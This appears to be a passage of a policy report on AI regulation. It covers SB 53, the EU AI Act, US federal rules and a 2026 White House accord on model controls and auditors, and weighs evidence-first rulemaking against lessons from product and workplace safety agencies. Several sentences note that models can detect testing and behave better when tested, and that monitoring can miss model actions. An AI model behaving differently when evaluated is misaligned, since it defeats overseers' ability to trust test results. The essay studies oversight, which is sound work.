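The Act is also easier to update than SB 53. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the Act presumes that a model trained with 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", but lets the regulator weigh other measures, such as test results or whether at least 10,000 businesses use the model. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a dangerous model that falls below that threshold. To change the definition in SB 53, California's officials would have to ask the Legislature.

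### Two federal rules and a change of president

The US Commerce Department has both drafted a rule early and issued a binding rule before taking comments. In September 2024, after a pilot survey of companies, it proposed requiring quarterly reports on training plans, security and safety tests, and allowed 30 days for comment. President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal in January 2025, and the department never finalised the proposal.

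In the same month, a week before President Biden left office, the department issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which limited exports of advanced AI chips. Close allies could buy them freely, most other countries faced caps, and adversaries could buy none. It was an interim final rule, and companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply and to comment. On 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, arguing that it would burden American companies and damage relations with other countries.

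One of these was a draft and the other was already in force, but the same election ended both. A longer evidence stage would have left even less time for either before the new administration took office. It might have built enough support for the reporting rule to survive, as disclosure rules later did in two states, but neither state had recently changed governors.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration's approach has been mostly voluntary and partly secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a framework under which the government gets early access to frontier models and reviews them before wider release. The White House did not publish the framework. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked it to do so. The letter's 28 signatories range from Public Citizen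 on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that some details might need to stay secret, but argued that a process known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller developers and leave Congress legislating without knowing how the reviews worked. Outsiders had neither the evidence nor the rules, so this case does not quite fit any of the orderings in this debate.

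On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI. The accord calls for four layers of control at each company, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

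- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duties, though its text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as Washington's response to a series of alarming safety failures and reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

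The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post) quotes the White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

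The auditors will report to the companies' boards, and the terms published so far don't require anyone to release the findings. If Congress or an agency later writes these measures into law, it will probably start from the standards the companies set for themselves in January. Those standards would then work like a draft rule that the covered companies wrote without public comment. To avoid that, a rule-writer could ask now for the auditors' findings, or at least for a public summary of which controls failed.

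A federal statute could also end the reporting duties under California's SB 53 after the state had published only one or two yearly summaries. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists a White House proposal, not yet enacted, that would override state AI laws.

### What AI developers can keep back

A regulator that wanted to publish evidence first would soon be limited by how little developers disclose. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on their disclosures, and they averaged 31% on how they reduce risks and 15% on the effects of their models after release. Some of the missing information is a trade secret, and some would help attackers. Developers also lack some of it themselves. For example, a company that lets anyone download its model can't see what most people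 do with it.

On trade secrets, Bommasani and colleagues think companies lose little by publishing what their competitors already know, and can give the rest to the government in confidence. SB 53 lets developers black out what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This is better than silent omission, but nobody outside the company checks a redaction before publication, so an official who relied on the published documents would be working from the developer's own selection.

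Security is a stronger reason for secrecy. A method for bypassing one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models too, so publishing it could expose products whose developers have had no chance to fix them. Bommasani and colleagues would let companies publish general facts about a risk and warn other developers before releasing the details, as people who find software flaws already do. This works for flaws that can be repaired, but less well when a test shows that a model gives useful help with a pathogen, because the details of that help are themselves dangerous. A regulator could publish the test score and marking method, but not the questions and answers that an independent scientist would need to check them.

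A third difficulty is that much of the evidence exists only inside the companies. In the developers' documents that Bommasani and colleagues relied on, Anthropic said it had added stronger protections to a model in May 2025 because it could not rule out that they were needed, and Google reported that a model had passed its early-warning level for help with cyberattacks. These admissions are credible because they are unflattering, but the companies chose when and how to make them. The tests are also limited, since models can often detect that they are being tested and may behave better as a result.

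Partial publication can also mislead careful readers. If a developer published a report arguing that its models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm, but left out examples in which its monitoring missed what a model was doing, people who read only that report would be too confident in its conclusion.

The developer might have good reasons for withholding each example, so a regulator would need a compromise. A reviewer with full access can publish a judgement on secret material without releasing it, provided that the company can't edit the judgement. Without such a reviewer, an early evidence report based on companies' published documents could spread the same overconfidence under a government's name.

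### Comparing the cases

| Case | What came first in public | What followed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | A bill | Veto, September 2024 | Dead |
| California, SB 53 | Draft and final reports, 2025 | A narrower disclosure law, September 2025 | In force; first state summaries due January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A bill | Amendments that followed California | Duties start January 2027 |
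| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The law, 2024 | Late standards, then a delay | Duties start December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Three drafts, 2024–2025 | Final code, July 2025 | In use; Meta has not signed |
| US reporting rule | Proposed rule, September 2024 | Revocation of the order behind it | Never finalised |
| US chip-export rule | Interim final rule, January 2025 | Decision to rescind, May 2025 | Not enforced |
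| White House accord | The signed accord, September 2026 | Dates, December 2026 | Voluntary; first deadline is 31 December |

California's experience gives only limited support for publishing evidence first. SB 1047 failed without a report and SB 53 passed after one, but SB 53 also asked much less of companies. It created no new oversight board and prescribed no safety standard. Newsom might have signed SB 53 without any report, and a bill as demanding as SB 1047 might have failed even with one. New York also passed a similar law the same year as SB 53 without a study of its own.

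The order wasn't random either. Newsom asked for evidence because he had already rejected a strict bill, while the Biden administration issued its chip rule quickly because it was about to leave office. In both cases, the politics that determined the order probably also determined the result. The cases also influenced one another. New York adapted California's law, California drew on the international panel, and several governments used similar computing thresholds. The eight cases in the table therefore amount to far fewer than eight independent tests.

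Whether a rule survives is easy to record, but it is the wrong measure, because a bad rule can last and a good one can be dropped when the government changes. Nobody has yet shown that any of these rules made a model safer or helped a regulator learn something it wouldn't otherwise have learned. California's first incident summary could begin to test whether they help regulators learn more, depending on how much is left after the state removes anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

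Shared wording between a report and a law is better evidence of the report's influence than a count of successes. Some of the California report's tests for thresholds were carried into SB 53, which shows that publishing evidence first can affect what a law contains, at least in the parts that companies didn't contest.

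## Whether there is time for a separate evidence stage

Susan Dudley estimated that an early notice would add 90 days, and Sidney Shapiro estimated nine to 15 months, counting the time an agency needs to answer the comments, but neither measured the delay. The closest thing to a test comes from the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods. Congress began requiring it to publish an advance notice before most of its safety rules in 1981 and made that step optional in 2008.

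### Three stages for product safety rules

CPSC's *Rulemaking* sets out the old procedure:

1. In an advance notice, the Commission described the risk, the options it was considering and any existing standards, and asked for comments. It also invited anyone to submit a standard or announce a plan to write a voluntary one.
2. In a proposed rule, it published its draft and took comments again.
3. Before issuing the final rule, it had to make detailed findings on matters such as costs, benefits and alternatives.

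On paper, the first stage was short. The legislative notes on CustomsMobile show that the Commission had to wait at least 60 days after the notice before proposing a rule. *15 USC 2058* allows 12 months from notice to proposal and another 60 days to the final rule, and the Commission can extend either period for good cause. But much of the work on a notice comes before anyone can comment on it. Staff write a briefing package, lawyers review it, and the commissioners hold a briefing and a meeting, then vote on the text.

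In *Held Back*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Gosselar (2008) found that the Commission had met the 14-month timetable only once under President George W. Bush. Seven rules in progress since at least 2004 were still unfinished, an average of 5.9 years after their advance notices. The proposed rule on baby bath seats came 29 months after its notice, and the one on flammable clothing came 53 months after. The 5.9-year average overstates the usual delay because the list excludes rules that the Commission finished promptly.

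Robert Adler, a commissioner since 2009, gave a Senate subcommittee counts covering a longer period. The table follows his *Statement of Robert S. Adler, Commissioner* (2019).

| Period | Procedure | Safety rules issued |
|---|---|---|
| First eight years | Ordinary notice and comment | About 24 |
| 1981 to 2009 | Compulsory advance notice (until 2008) and extra findings | 9 |
| 2009 to 2019 | Optional advance notice and extra findings | 1 |
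| 2009 to 2019 | Streamlined route for infant products | About 20 |

Rules came more slowly after the advance notice became optional, which suggests that the notice had not been the main obstacle. The comparison isn't clean, because after 2008 a small staff also had to write the infant standards. Adler's first row may also overstate the early pace. Regulation's *Back-Door Rulemaking* (1984) says that the Commission had issued only three mandatory standards by 1978, so Adler probably included rules under older laws on fabrics and hazardous substances.

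Even so, the delay seems to have come mostly from other requirements. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2014), the Commission must defer to a voluntary industry standard if the standard is adequate and companies will largely follow it, and must compare the costs and benefits of the alternatives. At the time of the report, the Commission had been considering a rule on flammable furniture since 1994 without issuing one, partly because some flame retardants may cause cancer. It proposed a table-saw rule in 2017 and had to propose it again in November 2023, according to its entry in the federal regulatory agenda.

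The Commission had three advantages in writing the infant-product rules. It started from existing voluntary standards, it did not have to make the extra findings, and Congress told it to issue standards for two kinds of product every six months. An AI regulator could get some of these advantages by starting from the reporting laws in California and New York.

The advance notice did help produce voluntary standards for cribs and bed rails. The crib industry refused to strengthen its standard until the Commission published a notice in December 1996, and it issued a better standard in 1999. Bed rail makers adopted a standard in 2003, after the Commission had published a notice and voted to propose a rule. In both cases the new voluntary standard halted the Commission's own rule, and Gosselar found signs years later that the agency still wasn't satisfied. An early notice about AI could also lead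 companies to adopt a voluntary standard that halts the regulator's rule.

### Workplace and chemical rules

GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) examined 58 significant standards that OSHA, the workplace safety agency, finished between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of 93 months from the first public sign of work to the final rule, and 39 of those months came after the proposal. So OSHA spent an average of about 54 months on a standard before it published a draft.

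OSHA must consult a panel of small businesses before it proposes some rules. Officials estimated that this adds about eight months, which is the most direct figure available for the delay from a compulsory early stage. The officials were not neutral, since they told GAO that the panels were too formal and duplicated the later hearings. But eight months is close to the low end of Shapiro's range and well above Dudley's 90 days.

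Delaying a rule can lead to deaths. According to 2012 testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, investigators had warned nearly six years earlier that OSHA needed a rule on combustible dust. OSHA still had no rule two years after the warning, when sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 workers. Three years after that, iron dust killed five more in Tennessee.

The two-step process under EPA's chemicals law was about as slow. EPA took about four years to make risk findings on the first ten chemicals, and the five rules it completed came three to four years later. It spent part of the second step revising its findings because a new administration changed the assumptions. An AI regulator that took four years over its findings would have needed all the time since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

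### Does procedure slow agencies down?

*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, by Susan Webb Yackee and Jason Webb Yackee, found that agencies issued many rules, and did so fairly quickly, from 1983 to 2006. The study covered all active rule-writing agencies and tested the belief, held by many lawyers, that extra procedure has made rulemaking slow and rigid, known as ossification. Procedural requirements may even have sped rules up, though the effect may have faded or reversed as proposals got older.

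*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examined whether procedural requirements slow rulemaking, going back to 1950. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) discusses it alongside a 1992 study by Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong, who found barely any link between White House review and how long EPA took on 150 rules.

These results are weak evidence about whether there is time for a separate evidence stage. The finding about ageing proposals suggests that the researchers measured time from when the agency published its draft. If so, an agency that moved work to before the draft would look faster even if the whole process took longer. Counts of all rules also include many routine ones.

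In the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, Richard Pierce replied to the Yackees that the people who know the agencies best consider slowness a serious problem. His evidence is testimony rather than measurement, but OSHA's 93 months make it hard to dismiss for safety rules.

Politics and deadlines may affect how long a rule takes more than the number of steps does. *A Race for the Regs*, which used federal agenda data from 1997 to 2014, found that agencies finished rules faster when one party controlled Congress and the presidency, and faster still when Congress had set a deadline. GAO found that the nine of 58 OSHA standards with a timetable set by Congress or a court took about 55 months, against roughly 100 for the rest. Congress had also excused OSHA from some procedures for at least three of the nine, so the deadlines don't explain the whole difference.

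### Does early input save time later?

Advocates of early evidence reply that time spent before drafting is recovered later. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) reports that David Sarvadi, a lawyer for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, told reporters OSHA should talk to people before it starts writing. According to GAO, OSHA staff meet employers and unions before they draft, so his complaint may have been that they didn't listen well enough.

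A rough check against GAO's dates doesn't support the claim that a long early stage leads to a quicker finish. GAO gives the dates when OSHA started, proposed and finished 56 of the standards. The half that reached a proposal soonest, within about 3.6 years, took an average of 2.7 more years to finish. The half with longer preparation took 3.9 more years.

They don't refute the claim, because difficult subjects probably take longer at every stage, and a long early stage doesn't necessarily involve much consultation. GAO's Revae Moran told the same reporters that OSHA sometimes starts work on a subject, such as scaffolding, then puts it aside for years.

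If involving people before a rule is proposed saves time, negotiated rulemaking should be faster than the usual process. In negotiated rulemaking, an agency brings the interested parties together to agree on a text before proposing it, partly in the hope of avoiding lawsuits. Research has found that these rules take as long as others and that opponents challenge them in court more often. Checking the findings in an evidence report is easier than agreeing on a rule, so a separate evidence stage might do better, but no study has tested that.

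Adding staff speeds up rulemaking. OSHA proposed a rule on repetitive strain injuries in November 1999 and finished it a year later by using nearly 50 staff instead of the typical five. Work on other standards suffered, and Congress then cancelled the rule.

### How quickly AI evidence goes out of date

Evidence about AI models may go out of date before a comment period ends, whereas evidence about refrigerators stays accurate for years. Suppose AI agents could complete a quarter of a set of research tasks in March and half of them in October. A regulator that stopped collecting evidence in March would report that agents failed at three-quarters of the tasks, but by October they would fail at only half. In early 2025, Yoshua Bengio's international panel found that models couldn't carry out projects lasting several days, and that finding has already gone out of date in a similar way.

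New releases cause the same problem. At the rate of a developer that released four models in seven weeks, about seven would come out during a 90-day notice period. Some might be cheaper or smaller versions of others, so not every release would necessarily be a jump in ability.

An evidence report would stay useful for longer if it concentrated on how developers test, monitor and report, and treated individual models' scores as examples from a particular date. A model's score may be obsolete within weeks, but a flaw in how companies investigate incidents could persist through several generations of models.

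### Three schedules for one rule

Suppose a new regulator has to make frontier developers report incidents and test results, and also has to limit the release of models that fail certain tests. No duty exists when it starts. The durations below are illustrative, and optimistic by American standards:

- Gathering evidence takes three months.
- An evidence report takes two months to write, two for comments and one to revise.
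- Drafting and clearing a rule takes four months, comments take two, and answering them and finishing the rule takes four.
- The rule takes effect two months after publication, because American law generally delays major rules by 60 days.
- A rule that only requires reports takes half as long to draft and to finish, and needs no separate evidence-gathering because state laws provide a model.

In the third schedule, the regulator issues the reporting duty by itself and uses the first reports in its evidence report on limits.

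| Month | Draft first | Evidence first | Reports early, limits later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts gathering evidence | Starts gathering evidence | Starts drafting the reporting duty |
| 2 | | | Proposes the reporting duty |
| 3 | Starts drafting | Starts writing the report | |
| 4 | | | Comments close |
| 5 | | Publishes the report | |
| 6 | | | Issues the reporting duty |
| 7 | Proposes the rule | Comments on the report close | |
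| 8 | | Starts drafting | **Reporting duty takes effect** |
| 9 | Comments close | | |
| 11 | | | Starts writing the evidence report |
| 12 | | Proposes the rule | |
| 13 | Issues the rule | | Publishes the report |
| 14 | | Comments close | |
| 15 | **Rule takes effect** | | Comments on the report close |
| 16 | | | Starts drafting limits |
| 18 | | Issues the rule | |
| 20 | | **Rule takes effect** | Proposes limits |
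| 22 | | | Comments close |
| 26 | | | Issues limits |
| 28 | | | **Limits take effect** |

In the next table, the age of the evidence is the time since the last month in which a new finding could still shape the draft. That is month 3 in the draft-first schedule. In the other two schedules, it is the month when comments on the evidence report close.

| | Draft first | Evidence first | Reports early, limits later |
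|---|---|---|---|
| Months without any duty | 15 | 20 | 8 |
| Months without limits on models | 15 | 20 | 28 |
| Age of the evidence when limits take effect | 12 months | 13 months | 13 months |

The evidence stage adds five months but hardly changes the age of the evidence, because comments on the report bring in new findings just before drafting starts. Under every schedule, the limits rest on evidence about a year old. By month 28, the regulator that started with reports has been receiving new results for 20 months, so it is better able to see whether its limits are out of date.

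Waiting for company reports before starting the evidence stage leaves the longest period without limits. A regulator could shorten that period by running the evidence-first schedule from month 0 alongside the reporting rule. The reporting duty would still start in month 8, and the limits would take effect in month 20. This needs two teams at once, and the evidence report would appear in month 5, before companies had to share anything, though reports arriving from month 8 could still inform the draft limits. For a regulator with enough staff, this version looks better than waiting.

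By preventing a second round of comments, early criticism could make up for the five months that the evidence stage adds. If commenters expose a serious error in the draft-first proposal, and the regulator has to redraft it and ask for comments again, the rule takes effect six months later, in month 21. That is one month later than under the evidence-first schedule. So the evidence stage saves time on average only if it prevents a second round that would otherwise have had more than a five-in-six chance of happening.

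A defeat in court causes a longer delay. If it sets a rule back two years, the evidence stage makes up for the time it takes by cutting the chance of losing by about 21 percentage points. Two years may be too low an estimate, since OSHA took seven years to issue a permanent benzene standard after two defeats. Nobody has measured how much early publication reduces either risk.

Agencies would struggle to keep to any of these schedules. The truckers' rule took about 25 months from its advance notice to its effective date. The fastest of the 58 standards GAO reviewed took 15 months, and a court later struck it down. If every step took twice as long, the reporting duty would start in month 16 under the third schedule, month 30 under draft first and month 40 under evidence first. The limits in the third schedule would arrive in month 56, after the end of a four-year presidential term.

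### Tools for moving faster and revising later

An interim final rule could bring the reporting duty into force in about month 2, as soon as staff had drafted it. The regulator would need to show good cause for skipping public comments, and courts have examined OSHA's claims of urgency closely. OSHA can issue an emergency standard if workers face grave danger and the standard is necessary to protect them, but must replace it within six months. Courts suspended or struck down all or part of five of the nine emergency standards OSHA issued between 1971 and 1983, and OSHA had not issued another when GAO reported in 2012. OSHA estimated that six months of protection under its 1983 asbestos standard would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the court found the estimate too uncertain.

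An AI regulator would have much less data than OSHA had on asbestos. It would also have to explain why a duty to file reports couldn't wait for two months of comments. The safer course is for the legislature to authorise an interim reporting rule in the statute. The main risks would then be that the regulator never revisits the rule, as has happened with many interim rules, or that the next government cancels it, as with the chip-export rule. The statute could reduce the first risk by ending the interim rule after 12 months unless the regulator finishes a permanent one.

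Expiry and review dates deal with ageing evidence directly. A review date requires the regulator to reconsider a rule, and an expiry date ends the rule unless the regulator acts. EPA must review its technology-based limits on toxic air pollutants at least every eight years. OSHA has no such duty, and most of the industry standards it adopted in its first two years had not changed by 2012. Review dates fail when agencies miss them, as EPA did with its five-year air quality reviews, and expiry dates let opponents get rid of a rule by waiting for it to lapse.

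A regulator could put expiry dates on numerical limits but only review dates on the reporting duty, because if the reporting duty lapsed, the regulator would lose the evidence it needed to renew the limits. An eight-year interval is far too long for AI, and SB 53's yearly review is closer to the right one.

The regulator could also keep its thresholds in an annex that it can change by a shorter procedure, without reopening the main rule. CPSC has a similar arrangement for some products. When a standards organisation revises a voluntary standard, the new version becomes mandatory 180 days after the organisation notifies CPSC, unless CPSC objects within 90 days. This is quick, but it gives much of the initiative to the standards organisation. GAO found that CPSC staff could not vote on voluntary standards, and that arguments over the standard for window-blind cords had gone on since 1994. For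 AI, the regulator should write the changes itself and publish the evidence for each one.

Courts may require that evidence anyway. The 15-month OSHA rule set or updated limits for more than 400 air contaminants at once. A federal appeals court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA hadn't shown that each substance posed a significant risk at its existing limit. An AI annex that changed ten thresholds based on one general report could fail in the same way, unless the statute allowed a less demanding test.

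A regulator with a standing public evidence file would not have to start each study from nothing. It would open the file on its first day and keep adding test results, incident summaries and outside criticism, so that any draft rule could cite a dated version. The Mine Safety and Health Administration builds up similar knowledge internally, because its inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year. Its officials told GAO that this knowledge helps them write standards. They had issued five emergency standards since 1987 without a legal challenge. By contrast, OSHA depends largely on visits that employers allow, and needs at least a year to prepare an industry survey and get it approved.

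The CPSC's experience shows how company objections can delay such a file. Before the agency releases information that identifies a manufacturer, it must usually let the company comment on the accuracy and fairness of the release, and the company can sue to stop it. Adler said that this costs hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and sometimes delays a release for months. An AI regulator would face this problem with nearly every entry, since outsiders could often guess which of a few developers an anonymous report described. The law could set a short period for companies to object and let the regulator publish the undisputed parts in the meantime. The file would also need an editor, or companies could bury the useful findings under hundreds of favourable ones.

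Fixed comment windows, such as 45 days for every report and draft, stop companies from delaying the process by asking for extensions. They can also shut out small groups, which need longer to read a technical document than a company with a legal department. Publishing a timetable months ahead would help those groups more than a late extension.

A comment window limits only the people who comment. CPSC's law also set a timetable for the agency, but the agency could extend it for good cause and mostly ignored it. By Gosselar's count, it published only one formal extension in the Bush years. An AI statute could, for example, require a regulator that missed the deadline for its evidence report to publish, within 30 days, whatever findings it had and start drafting rules from those.
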